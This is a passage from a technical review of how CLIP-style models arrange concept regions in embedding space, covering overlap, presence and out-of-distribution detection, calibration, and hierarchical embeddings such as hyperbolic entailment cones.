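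Scores differ so much between models that it is hard to guess what CLIP would score. ViT, which had already been trained on class labels, scored 57% to 59% before the additional training, while BEiT scored only about 20%. The smaller BEiT model reached about 40% in a middle layer. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image represent low-level detail again in their last layers. CLIP is trained with a different aim, so its regions have to be tested separately.

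Convex regions may also be arranged differently from how people would arrange them. Dorszewski and colleagues compared the smaller data2vec model's choices with people's when picking the odd one out of three images. Training the model to classify ImageNet pictures lowered its agreement with people from 41.2% to 33.8%, while its convexity rose by 26 points.

The capsule results can't show whether CLIP's concept regions are convex, because any set of points, convex or not, fits inside a wide enough cap. The two groups of "stripes" images suggest that some occupied regions have gaps, which convex regions would not have.

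### Where overlap comes from

Some overlap is correct, since a photograph of a dog on a sofa belongs to both the dog and sofa regions. The regions of objects that often appear together are also closer. If many pictures of laptops include tables, the laptop region extends towards pictures of tables, and a picture of a table without a laptop may fall inside a boundary drawn around the laptop region. Using photographs or crops with only one object should reduce this effect.

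Even in pictures of a single object, concept regions overlap when one class includes another. Every poodle is a dog, so the region for poodles lies inside the region for dogs. If the labels are incomplete, a separation score can count this overlap as an error. Tang and colleagues treat "zebra" and "zebras" as separate concepts, so a photograph with only the plural label counts as having no zebra. Merging equivalent names would remove this error, but poodles and dogs would still overlap.

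Regions can also overlap because different concepts look alike. A husky can look very much like a wolf, and an encoder that responds to shape, fur and background will place their photographs close together. Contrastive training can move them apart when captions distinguish the two animals, but this is harder when the visible differences are small. This kind of overlap should remain even when each photograph shows a single object and is labelled correctly, and it should be greatest between similar-looking classes.

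None of these explanations accounts for most of the overlap that Tang and colleagues measured. Very few photographs without zebras contain anything that looks like a zebra or usually appears beside one. Yet if the zebra capsule is typical, it contains about three quarters of all zebra-free photographs in an average layer of ViT-B/32. This is probably because all image embeddings share much of their direction and the capsule has to be wide enough to include the most unusual zebra photograph.

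A narrow image cone creates overlap, as a small calculation illustrates. In COCO, a typical image has a cosine of about 0.69 with the average direction. Suppose that, once the component along that direction is removed, each dog photograph has a cosine of 0.4 with a "dog" direction and every other photograph has a cosine of 0. A typical dog photograph then has a cosine of 0.75 with the centre of the dog region, and a typical unrelated photograph has 0.64.

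But images differ in how close they are to the average. An unrelated photograph whose cosine with the average direction is 0.80 has a cosine of 0.74 with the dog centre, while a dog photograph whose cosine with the average direction is 0.55 has a cosine of 0.64 with the dog centre. Any cap around the dog centre that includes this dog therefore also includes the unrelated photograph. If we remove the average direction from every embedding and rescale, both dog photographs have a cosine of 0.4 with the dog centre and both unrelated ones have a cosine of 0. Whitening should reduce overlap for the same reason, although the dog on the sofa would still belong to both regions.

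## Can the model tell whether a concept is present at all?

Zero-shot classification assumes that one of the listed labels is right. A photo search, a content filter or a robot looking for a chair often has to decide whether one named thing is present. Getting a yes or no from a CLIP-style model requires dividing the embedding sphere into a part that counts as "dog", for example, and a part that doesn't. Different methods produce regions of different shapes.

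### Why "dog or cat?" is easier

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dim photograph of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.23 with "dog" and lower scores with "cat" and "wolf", while a clear photograph of a wolf has 0.30 with "wolf", 0.26 with "dog" and a lower score with "cat". Choosing the label with the highest score classifies both photographs correctly. But any threshold for "dog" that accepts the dog also accepts the wolf. Anything that shifts all of an image's scores by the same amount leaves the highest-scoring label unchanged, but it can change whether a score passes a threshold.

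Even an ideal contrastive model would have this problem, because its score would measure PMI rather than presence. In the earlier example of the poodle photograph, "groomer" had a PMI of 3.9, "dog" 3.0 and "mammal" 0.7. A threshold of 3.5 would accept "groomer", although there is no groomer in the photograph, and reject "dog".

PMI also has a different maximum for each caption. Since p(y|x) can't exceed 1, the ratio p(y|x)/p(y) can't exceed 1/p(y). If "dog" makes up 2% of captions, no picture can make it more than 50 times more likely, so its PMI can't exceed 3.9. A caption with a frequency of 0.1% can reach 6.9. At a temperature of 0.01, these maximums differ by 0.03 in cosine, six times the median margin by which correct labels won in Ren and colleagues' tests. Even a perfect model would therefore need different thresholds for different words.

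### A fixed threshold draws a cap

The simplest test accepts every image whose cosine similarity with the text exceeds a threshold c, which makes the region a spherical cap around the text embedding. In *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification*, Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024) built 1,000 yes-or-no tasks from ImageNet and chose the c that gave the best F1 score, averaged over the "present" and "absent" classes. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are accepted), and it is high only when both are high.

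They then used the same threshold for CLIP on six other datasets. Each task had one target class and 100 images, half of which showed that class. The average F1 was 78.8%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

But the best threshold varied between concepts. The iNaturalist dataset arranges photographs of living things in a family tree, from single species up to groups such as plants. Bendou and colleagues found that the wider the group, the lower the cosines between its name and its pictures. A single threshold would therefore reject many plants if it were set for species names, or accept many wrong species if it were set for "plants". The ceiling on PMI could explain part of this pattern if broad names are more common in captions. Broad names can also score low because people seldom use them for such pictures, as with "mammal".

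### A negative text draws a half-space

Instead of choosing a number, one can compare the query with a text that stands for everything else, such as "other". An image passes if

v·(t_dog − t_other) > 0

This is a label cell for a list of two labels, so it covers exactly half of the sphere. *QuASH* (Pekkanen, Verdoja and Kyrki, 2025) studied this rule for robots that store embeddings in a map of their surroundings and search it by text. Its image tests used LSeg, a segmentation model that gives each pixel its own embedding in a space shared with text, so the results apply to pixel embeddings and not to CLIP's embeddings of whole images.

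The results depend heavily on the negative word. In maps built with LSeg, the average F1 was 0.561 with "other", 0.463 with "background" and 0.346 with "things". "Other" has an advantage in these maps because LSeg uses it as its background label. With the OpenSeg encoder, "texture" worked better than "other", although both scored below 0.2.

Pekkanen and colleagues also tried a vector of zeros as the negative, which is equivalent to a fixed cosine threshold of zero. With LSeg, this found every correct part of the map but accepted so much else that precision was only 2.5%. Zero is a poor threshold, so this result is little evidence of how well a carefully chosen cap would do.

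Bendou and colleagues replaced the single word with negatives suited to each query. They asked a language model for ten things people might visually confuse with the target, then tried two rules. The first required the image to match the target better than any of the ten, so the region is the target's cell in a list of eleven labels. The second compared the target with the average of the ten, which gives a half-space.

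Used alone, these rules did much worse than the fixed threshold, with F1 scores of 65.6% and 66.2%. A picture that resembles neither the target nor the negatives can still land on the target's side. To exclude such pictures, Bendou and colleagues averaged the two kinds of threshold. If n is the direction of the average negative and c the fixed threshold, an image passes when

v·t ≥ ½ v·n + ½ c

Moving the n term to the left gives v·(t − n/2) ≥ c/2. The region is still a cap, but its centre has moved away from the negatives. If t and n have a cosine of 0.8, the new centre is about 27 degrees from t.

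This combination reached 79.6%, only 0.8 points more than the fixed threshold alone. It scored 94% on both scenes and food but only 60% on iNaturalist and on satellite images. In the iNaturalist tasks, the negative images showed the target's nearest relatives, so the task was often to distinguish between very similar species.

### A classifier trained on words draws a curved region

Pekkanen and colleagues argue that neither a cap nor a half-space fits a concept well, because some directions in the space probably matter more than others for a given query. Their method, QuASH, estimates the region from many words. For each query, a language model writes 20 related and 20 unrelated words, and QuASH adds "other", "background" and "nothing" to the unrelated group. It embeds all the words and trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the two groups. QuASH trains the classifier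 without labelled images, then applies it to pixel embeddings.

With the kernel they chose, the classifier's score for a point v has the form

f(v) = Σ_i a_i exp(−g‖v − t_i‖²) + b

Here t_i is the embedding of word i, g controls how quickly a word's influence fades with distance, and training determines b and the weights a_i. Related words have positive weights and unrelated words negative ones. A point belongs to the region if its score is above zero. Each word raises or lowers the score around its embedding, so the boundary can curve, and the region can have holes or several separate parts.

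The table compares this classifier with the "other" rule, for which Pekkanen and colleagues averaged each text over 63 prompt templates.

| Images | Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | "other" | 0.680 | 0.536 | 0.929 |
| COCO | QuASH | 0.786 | 0.696 | 0.901 |
| Pascal Context | "other" | 0.654 | 0.540 | 0.831 |
| Pascal Context | QuASH | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.643 |
| Matterport (indoor scenes) | "other" | 0.544 | 0.448 | 0.691 |
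| Matterport (indoor scenes) | QuASH | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.616 |

Precision rises and recall falls on all three datasets, as expected when a smaller region replaces half of the space. On COCO, the gain in precision far outweighs the loss in recall. In one example, the "other" rule confused a refrigerator with a microwave oven, while QuASH distinguished them. But QuASH changes both the shape of the boundary and the number of negative words, so these results don't show how much the curved boundary contributes.

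The advantage disappeared when Pekkanen and colleagues searched LSeg maps instead of images. With words from the language model, F1 was 0.396, compared with 0.561 for "other". Replacing those words with class names from the dataset raised F1 to about 0.57. They then kept these names as the related words and changed only the unrelated ones. F1 was 0.576 when the unrelated words named other classes in the dataset, 0.528 when they came from the language model, and 0.378 when they were random dictionary words. The unrelated words evidently need to name the other things the classifier will encounter.

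For CLIP itself, the modality gap adds a difficulty. Image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, so a curved boundary fitted closely around words might not extend usefully to the images.

### Images that fit none of the labels

Out-of-distribution detection is the related task of deciding whether an image belongs to any class on a list. Researchers usually report the false-positive rate at 95% recall, as Yu and colleagues did for their mixture model. Most methods for CLIP use label texts instead of the density of image embeddings.

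Maximum concept matching, or MCM, applies a softmax to an image's cosines with all K labels and takes the highest probability:

S(v) = max_k [exp(v·t_k/T) / Σ_j exp(v·t_j/T)]

A low S means no label stands out. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) show that when T is large compared with the spread of the scores, S depends almost entirely on the highest cosine minus the average cosine, which they call sharpness. The accepted region is then roughly a collection of K caps, each centred on one label's embedding minus the average label embedding.

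Sharpness doesn't depend on how high the cosines are overall, which De la Jara and colleagues call the level. MaxLogit uses only the highest cosine, so its region is a set of caps around the embeddings of the label texts.

NegLabel adds thousands of negative words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, choosing words whose embeddings lie far from the labels. Its score is the share of the softmax that goes to the original labels:

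S(v) = Σ_labels exp(v·t/T) / [Σ_labels exp(v·t/T) + Σ_negatives exp(v·t/T)]

With one label, one negative and a cut-off of one half, this method is the same as the comparison with "other". A longer list of negatives is more likely to include one that matches an unfamiliar image better than the labels do, but it can also include one that is a better match for an image that does belong. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ImageNet picture of a triceratops that scored higher with "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, than with its own label.

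Their method, InterNeg, tries to prevent this by comparing negative words with images instead of with label texts. It averages the embeddings of 16 pictures per class and keeps a word only if, for every class, the word lies further from the average than the class's label does. During use, it also turns images that clearly don't belong to any class into new negative text embeddings. The table gives false-positive rates for CLIP with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The last column is for images that closely resemble ImageNet's classes.

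| Method | Four traditional datasets | Far from ImageNet | Close to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9% | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 23.7% | 69.5% |
| InterNeg | 14.0% | 17.0% | 65.4% |

Better word selection accounts for little of InterNeg's gain. On the four traditional datasets, it lowered the rate only from 25.4% to 24.1%, and the negatives made from images produced most of the remaining reduction. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing words differently gave a similarly modest reduction, from 23.8% to 21.6%, with a larger CLIP model. Even InterNeg accepts about two thirds of unfamiliar images that resemble the listed classes.

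The ranking of methods also depends on the list. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven methods on 17 datasets with CLIP, and every one had a false-positive rate above 80% on at least one of them. These are some of their results:

| Images that belong | MaxLogit | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75% | 61% | 47% |
| Bird species | 2% | 23% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 61% | 98% | 38% |
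| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 24% | 32% | 70% |

For bird species, the overall level of the similarity scores almost completely separates birds from other pictures, but MCM discards it. On ImageNet, the sharpness of the scores is more useful than their level. The words NegLabel adds help on ImageNet but hurt on CIFAR-100 and digits, and its selection procedure chose nearly the same words for very different lists of classes.

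De la Jara and colleagues then accepted an image only if its level, sharpness and original score were all typical of images that belong. This lowered the average false-positive rate across five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM and from 40.2% to 30.1% for MaxLogit. Replacing the added measures with random noise raised MCM's rate to 54.1%, so the gain doesn't come merely from a stricter rule. Absolute closeness to a label and comparison with other labels each seem to provide information that the other lacks.

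### What confidence scores and label sets guarantee

A softmax probability of 0.8 for "dog" is the model's confidence in choosing "dog" from a list of labels, not the probability that the picture contains a dog. Levine and colleagues use the standard definition of calibration, by which a model is calibrated if, across many images, about 80 of every 100 labels it chooses with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A photograph that shows both a dog and a cat might get 0.5 for each label, although both animals are present.

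Levine and colleagues learned a single temperature for each model, which brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. For two ResNet-50 models trained on small datasets, this reduced the average gap from about 27 percentage points to between 6 and 8.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) describes how to apply it to CLIP. Suppose someone has 99 labelled images and wants the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the probability CLIP assigns to the correct label, so a high value means a poor match. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For a new image, the set then includes every label whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

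If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, regardless of the model's quality. A worse model needs larger label sets to achieve the same coverage. Across 15 datasets, a CLIP model with an average accuracy of 63.8% needed 5.5 labels per image for 90% coverage and 10.2 for 95%.

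The guarantee is an average over images, so some classes can fail almost every time even when average coverage is high. Sharma and Dutta set cut-offs for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to drawings. Average coverage fell only to about 86% for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, but between 10% and 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. Accuracy and coverage on the photographs were poor predictors of which classes would fail.

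Conformal prediction also assumes that the correct label is on the list, and a picture of something else can still produce a set of plausible labels. The same ranking argument can guarantee a presence test's recall, since a cut-off based on known dog photographs will accept a chosen share of new ones from the same source. The guarantee doesn't limit how many photographs of wolves the test also accepts.

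### Do SigLIP's scores work better?

SigLIP's training scores each image-text pair separately, which looks more like a presence test, although the batch size affects where the score crosses zero. Classification usually applies a softmax to SigLIP's scores, but *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) omits it because SigLIP was trained without one.

SigLIP's learned bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which images score highest for "dog". SigLIP would make a better presence test than CLIP only if its cosines were more comparable across images or concepts. De la Jara and colleagues' results offer some evidence that they are. MaxLogit, which relies on absolute cosines, had an average false-positive rate of 28.8% with SigLIP 2 and 40.2% with CLIP on the same five tasks. But SigLIP 2 was also trained on different data and with extra objectives, so the sigmoid loss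 may not explain the difference.

The evidence against SigLIP's scores mostly concerns other uses. Sharma and Dutta found that a conformal method that adds up probabilities produced nearly useless sets of labels from SigLIP's raw scores, which don't sum to 1. A presence test doesn't need them to, since several things can be present at once. *Language as a Label* argues that SigLIP's confidence reflects how well an image and a text match, not the probability of a class. However, its test used only 285 pictures of three postures, and SigLIP classified them at close to chance.

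### Does comparison come back through the negatives?

Many of the successful methods reintroduce comparison. NegLabel and QuASH explicitly compare the query with lists of other words. When searching for a single object, *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) subtracts the score of the best-matching word in a reference list from the query's score, then applies one threshold to the difference. The result depends on how far the query outscores its closest rival, even though the threshold looks like a membership test.

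A threshold test for a single object can also involve comparison with other objects. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) fitted presence thresholds for CLIP on web images, using an object detector to mark which objects were there. One of its tests looks for an object in separate crops of a picture. Before applying the threshold, the test subtracts each crop's median similarity to a set of object categories, because some crops score higher than others with everything. The paper correctly describes this rule as independent of the competing answers in a multiple-choice question, but the rule still compares the object with other categories. The best multiple-choice results came from a version that also used the objects named in the competing answers.

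There is a good case that detecting a concept need not be comparative, because a fixed threshold or trained classifier accepts or rejects each image without using a list chosen by the user. Adding "puppy" to such a list doesn't change whether a photograph passes the test for "dog". Any classifier learned from examples, including a linear probe, needs counterexamples in training, but that doesn't make its later decisions comparative. Bendou and colleagues' results support this view, since a single number carried over from ImageNet did nearly as well as a threshold adjusted with negative examples for each concept.

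A learned threshold is therefore a real membership test in that it defines a fixed region, but what the region means depends on the alternatives used to set the threshold. Bendou and colleagues chose theirs because it best separated ImageNet classes from one another. A threshold for dogs could be much lower if it only had to exclude cars than if it had to exclude wolves. QuASH's F1 changed when only the unrelated words changed, and results on closely related species were weak, which suggests that this dependence is large in practice.

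## How are broad and narrow concepts arranged?

Every dog is an animal, so a region for "animal" should contain the region for "dog". But a CLIP-style model turns each text into a single point on the unit sphere, and one point can't contain another. Cosine similarity can't show which concept includes the other either, because it has the same value whichever concept comes first.

Spherical caps can nest in principle. A cap around "animal" contains a cap around "dog" if its angular radius is at least the radius of the dog cap plus the angle between the two text embeddings. For example, if the dog cap has a cosine threshold of 0.3, its radius is 73 degrees, and if the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, they are 26 degrees apart. The animal cap then needs a radius of at least 98 degrees, which corresponds to a threshold of about −0.15 and covers more than half of the sphere. Label cells don't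 nest, because when "animal" and "dog" are both on the list, an image is assigned to only one of them.

### An order among similarities

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, test for hierarchy without choosing any radii. Take a tree of concepts and write h_u for the embedding of concept u. Let v be any concept below u in the tree, and w any concept that is neither below nor above u. The tree satisfies hierarchical angular separation if, for every such choice,

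cos(h_u, h_v) > cos(h_u, h_w)

"Dog" must therefore be closer to "poodle" and "spaniel" than to "cat" or "car". The condition ignores broader concepts such as "animal", which may lie closer to "dog" than some breeds do. If the condition holds for "dog", some cap around "dog" contains the embeddings of all the breeds and none from other branches. The concepts in those other branches limit how wide the cap can be. However, the cap contains only one point per concept, and the embeddings of individual photographs are much more scattered.

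To measure how far a model is from this ideal, Nguyen and colleagues find the cosine between the concept u and the least similar concept below it. The violation percentage is the share of concepts on other branches that are at least this similar to u. If 30 of 1,000 concepts on other branches meet this threshold, the score is 3%.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the measure to ImageNet's training pictures and the WordNet hierarchy of nouns. To limit the effect of outliers, they used a percentile cut-off instead of the single least similar concept. For images, a concept's embedding was the average over its pictures, and pictures of poodles also counted towards "dog". Shared pictures would make the averages for "poodle" and "dog" artificially similar, so they computed the two from separate halves of the data. As a control, they shuffled the ImageNet classes among the positions in the hierarchy.

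| Image representation | Mean violations | With the hierarchy shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 76.02% | 76.33% |
| Raw pixels | 26.51% | 50.95% |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 27.88% | 56.80% |
| Trained CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.95% | 32.93% |

The shuffled scores matter because averaging creates some of the order by itself. Even a "dog" category made of randomly chosen classes resembles those classes, since its average is computed from their pictures. Trained CLIP has less than a tenth as many violations as its shuffled control, while raw pixels and the untrained network each have about half as many as theirs. Pictures of related things evidently look somewhat alike before any learning, and training strengthens this order considerably. On a separate family tree of bird species, the trained model scored 3.8%, compared with 41.2% when the tree was shuffled.

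Text starts without this advantage, because the spelling of "poodle" doesn't show that a poodle is a kind of dog. Untrained text encoders had many violations at every level of the tree, while trained ones had few. Nguyen and colleagues obtained these text embeddings directly from the concepts' names, so averaging can't explain the result.

### How captions could pass the order to text

Nguyen and colleagues propose that text acquires the order from images because people caption similar pictures at different levels of detail. One photograph of a labrador has the caption "labrador", another "dog" and a third "animal". The caption "dog" therefore appears with pictures of labradors, corgis and many other breeds, and training draws its embedding towards the average of their embeddings.

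They analyse this in a simplified model where the image embeddings stay fixed and each text embedding is a vector that training can move freely. Let μ_dog be the average embedding of dog pictures and μ_all the average of all pictures. Ignoring random variation between pictures, the best text embedding points in the direction

μ_dog − ξ μ_all

The first term comes from attraction to images captioned "dog", and the second from repulsion by images in general. For InfoNCE with strong regularisation (a penalty on long vectors), ξ = ½ + N/(2MN_dog), where N is the number of images, M the number of concepts and N_dog the number of images captioned "dog". For a caption of average frequency, N_dog is N/M and ξ is 1, so the text embedding loses all of the overall average. For more common captions, ξ is below 1, so the text embedding keeps part of that average.

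Suppose, in an invented space with three dimensions, that the average pictures lie at these points:

| Concept | Average picture | Text embedding when ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| labrador | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| corgi | (1, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, −0.5) |
| dog | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Siamese cat | (1, −1, 0.5) | (0, −1, 0.5) |

The dog average is the midpoint between the two breeds, and the overall average is (1, 0, 0). The text embedding of "dog" has a cosine of 0.89 with "labrador" and −0.89 with "Siamese cat", the same order of similarity as in the image embeddings.

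Subtracting the average can change the angles enough to reverse a close comparison, so it doesn't always preserve the order. The theorem allows for this by including near-violations in its bound. For each broad concept, the percentage of violations among texts is no higher than the combined percentage of violations and near-violations among images.

The proof fixes the images and replaces normalisation with regularisation, whereas real training updates both encoders at once and gives every embedding length 1. It also assumes that the pictures with a given caption cover all the narrower classes evenly. The InfoNCE version requires regularisation strong enough to make the softmax weights nearly equal, so that all pictures repel a caption about equally. In CLIP, which has a low temperature, the most similar mismatches account for nearly all of the repulsion. The theorem also requires the shift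 by the average to be small compared with the embeddings, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this fails for the real image averages they examined. The theorem therefore explains how the order could pass from images to text, but it doesn't guarantee the order measured in CLIP.

In simulations, Nguyen and colleagues found that text violations fell to zero with much weaker regularisation than the proof needs, which supports the mechanism under looser conditions. When they reassigned the broad captions to random pictures but kept each caption's frequency, violations rose substantially, so the order depends on which pictures the captions accompany.

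Real captions may reflect the order of broad and narrow concepts less clearly. People seldom caption a picture of a poodle "mammal", and the pictures that do have this caption may come mostly from zoos or textbooks. In the simplified model, all concepts that never appear as captions end up with the same text embedding. A real text encoder can give such a concept its own embedding if it has learned about the word from longer captions.

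### Several points, a spread or a subspace

Representing "animal" as a single point gives it no extent, even if the similarities are perfectly ordered. Some researchers have therefore replaced the point with an object that covers a region of the embedding space.

Uesaka and colleagues represent each image or text by a weighted point set, a collection of vectors v_i with weights w_i. A transformer already produces a vector for each image patch or word piece, and their encoders keep all of these instead of only one. The similarity of two sets is

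Σ_i Σ_j w_i w′_j k(v_i, v′_j)

where k is a function that scores two individual points. They wanted the sets to capture inclusion, as between dogs and poodles, but this similarity is symmetric, so it provides no test of which set contains the other.

The method slightly improved the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the embeddings. Average accuracy over 13 datasets rose from 67.0% to 69.0% for models trained on about 3 million pairs, and from 77.9% to 79.1% for models trained on about 12 million. These gains don't show that the sets act as regions. When Uesaka and colleagues required all weights to be positive, as they would be if each point marked part of a concept's region, zero-shot accuracy fell from 27.0% to 4.2%. When k was just the dot product, it was 27.3%, as good as with the full method. In that case the double sum equals the dot product of two single vectors, Σ w_i v_i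 and Σ w′_j v′_j, so each set acts as a single point.

A second option is to give each point a spread. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes ProLIP, whose encoders output a Gaussian distribution with a centre of length 1 and a separate variance for each coordinate. The matching score is the cosine between the two centres minus half the sum of all the variances. A broad text should have a larger variance than a specific image.

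To measure whether distribution p₁ lies inside p₂, Chun and colleagues use

H = log ∫ p₁(x)² p₂(x) dx − log ∫ p₁(x) p₂(x)² dx

Squaring a distribution emphasises its densest part. If p₁ is narrow and sits within a wide p₂, the first integral is larger and H is positive. Swapping the two distributions reverses the sign, so H depends on their order, unlike cosine similarity.

However, the sign of H reflects width more than position. In one dimension, working out the integrals shows that H is positive exactly when p₂ is the wider distribution, wherever the centres are. If p₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and p₂ has one of 2, H is 0.49 when the centres coincide and grows as they move apart. A wide distribution for "vehicle" would therefore count as containing a narrow one for "poodle". Another measure, such as the cosine between their centres, is needed to establish that the two concepts are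 related.

During training, an extra loss encourages H to be positive, so that a caption contains its image and an input with 75% of its pieces hidden contains the complete version. Chun and colleagues added this loss because the variances learned without it were often counterintuitive. For example, a general caption such as "photo" didn't always get a large variance. With the loss, texts have larger variances than images, and shorter texts tend to have larger variances than longer ones. The loss directly encourages the first pattern, so that pattern isn't evidence that breadth emerges from captions alone.

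ProLIP reached 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% for a CLIP model trained on the same number of examples. Using the variances and a few example images to reweight each class's prompts raised ProLIP's accuracy to 75.8%. A model can evidently represent breadth without becoming worse at ordinary classification, though most of the benefit is having a measure of breadth.

Subspaces provide a stricter kind of containment. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, represent a concept by all the combinations of a few vectors, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Broader concepts have more dimensions. If P_i is the matrix that projects onto the subspace of concept i, the degree to which j contains i is

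trace(P_i P_j) / trace(P_i)

The trace of P_i is the dimension of concept i's subspace. The score is 1 exactly when that subspace lies within the subspace of j. If "dog" is a line inside the plane for "animal", the score for "dog" within "animal" is 1, while the score for "animal" within "dog" is ½. Unlike H, this score is low when j is broad but unrelated to i and its subspace is nearly perpendicular to i's.

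Gradient-based training can't gradually adjust the number of dimensions, because it is a whole number, so Moreira and colleagues let each direction count by a fraction between 0 and 1 during training. They report the best results to date on reconstructing the WordNet hierarchy. They also report better results than models with one vector per sentence on judging whether one sentence implies another. These tests used only text, so it is unknown whether the approach would help with images.

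### Cones in hyperbolic space

The most developed alternative uses hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. The number of concepts in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so a tree fits well in this space, with broad concepts near the origin and narrow ones further out. MERU, published in 2023, was the first model to apply this idea to images and captions. HyCoCLIP added training on parts of images, such as a box around a dog paired with the caption "dog". PHyCLIP combines several hyperbolic spaces.

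In these models, each concept has an entailment cone that opens away from the origin, and anything inside the cone counts as an instance. The cone's half-angle is

ω = arcsin(min(1, 2K / (√c ρ)))

Here ρ is the length of the embedding, c measures how strongly the space curves, and K is a constant, usually 0.1. An embedding near the origin has a small ρ and therefore a wide cone. To test whether another point lies inside a concept's cone, the model measures the angle at the concept's point between the direction away from the origin and the direction to the other point. The other point is inside if this angle is smaller than ω. Training penalises an image that falls outside its caption's cone. HyCoCLIP also penalises a full caption that falls outside the cone of a caption for one part of the image, because the full caption is more specific.

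*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) examined seven released models of these three kinds and retrained others. With K = 0.1, a cone opens to the maximum half-angle of 90 degrees whenever √c ρ is 0.2 or less. Essentially all text cones in the trained models had reached this maximum, so "animal" and "poodle" had cones of the same width. In retrained HyCoCLIP models, at most 0.4% of images fell outside their captions' cones, but cones this wide make such a low rate easy to achieve.

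The space was almost flat where the embeddings lay. The largest value of √c ρ was 0.37, at which hyperbolic geometry stretches distances by only about 2%. In flat space, a cone with a half-angle of 90 degrees is a half-space, the set of points z with z·t > t·t for a concept at t. One half-space can contain another only if both face in the same direction, so cones this wide can't represent a hierarchy of nested regions.

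The penalty contributes to this outcome but isn't its only cause. Lowering the curvature c widens every cone at once, which reduces the penalty without teaching the model which concepts are broader. In six training runs, the penalty pushed the curvature down at every step until it reached the minimum allowed. When Kim and colleagues removed the penalty, the curvature still reached the minimum, but took about 10,000 steps instead of about 7,400.

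They also tested whether narrower concepts lie further from the origin, using the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and the broader groups that contain them. True pairs of a class and its group did not follow this order detectably more often than randomly matched pairs in any released model. The test could miss a modest effect, because an excess had to be at least 13.5 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It also can't detect a general tendency for broad terms to lie closer to the origin, because randomly matched pairs would show that tendency too. A separate test found that full captions tended to lie further from the origin than captions for parts of the same image.

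HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP are better than MERU and ordinary CLIP at finding pictures of broad concepts. Kim and colleagues searched ImageNet pictures for concepts near the top of the WordNet tree and scored the results by average precision, which is higher when correct pictures rank first. The base-size HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP models scored 0.33 to 0.34, while MERU and ordinary CLIP scored 0.18 to 0.19. All four did about equally well on narrow concepts. MERU is also hyperbolic, so the gain more likely comes from training on parts of images than from the geometry, although Kim and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of that training.

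### Narrower cones after training

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, got useful results from cones in the same HyCoCLIP model. A concept bottleneck model classifies an image by first scoring it for a list of named concepts. Instead of cosine similarity, Uyterlinde and colleagues used the score

a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where φ is the angle from the containment test and η sets how strict the test is. A concept is active if the image lies within η times the cone's half-angle.

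They independently confirmed a central finding of the audit, that K = 0.1 opened every text cone to 90 degrees. They therefore reduced K to 0.04 after training and discarded the concepts closest to the origin. The smaller K makes the cones differ in width again without changing the embeddings. With the model's curvature of 0.1, a concept of length 0.27 then has a half-angle of about 70 degrees, and one of length 0.35 has a half-angle of about 46 degrees.

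With only ten active concepts per decision, this method classified 34.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 15.5% for cosine similarity in the same HyCoCLIP model. With no limit on the number of concepts, the method scored 58.1% and cosine similarity 57.9%. The method therefore helps mainly in selecting a few informative concepts.

Uyterlinde and colleagues also checked how often a broader concept was active whenever a narrower one was, such as "building" with "school". On a dataset of scenes, the rates depended on the strictness η, and the comparison used equally many active concepts for both methods:

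| Strictness η | Cones | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (loosest) | 84% | 44% |
| 1.4 | 54% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 33% | 12% |
| 1.2 (strictest) | 17% | 5% |

Both columns use the same embeddings, so the improvement comes from how the method uses them. But containment is far from guaranteed, since the broader concept was missing in 83% of cases at the strictest setting. Hyperbolic geometry also isn't essential for consistency. A version of CLIP with flat geometry, further trained on hierarchy, reached 80% on scenes at the loosest setting and did better than the cones on ImageNet (82% against 75%).

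These results are compatible with the audit, which tested the cones as the models had learned them. Resizing the cones uses differences in embedding length that the original cones ignored. If broad terms merely tend to have shorter embeddings, they get wider cones and become active more often, which raises the consistency score even if no cone specifically contains its own narrower concepts. Repeating the consistency test with randomly matched broad and narrow concepts would show how much of the improvement comes from this general tendency.

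## How are combinations and negations represented?

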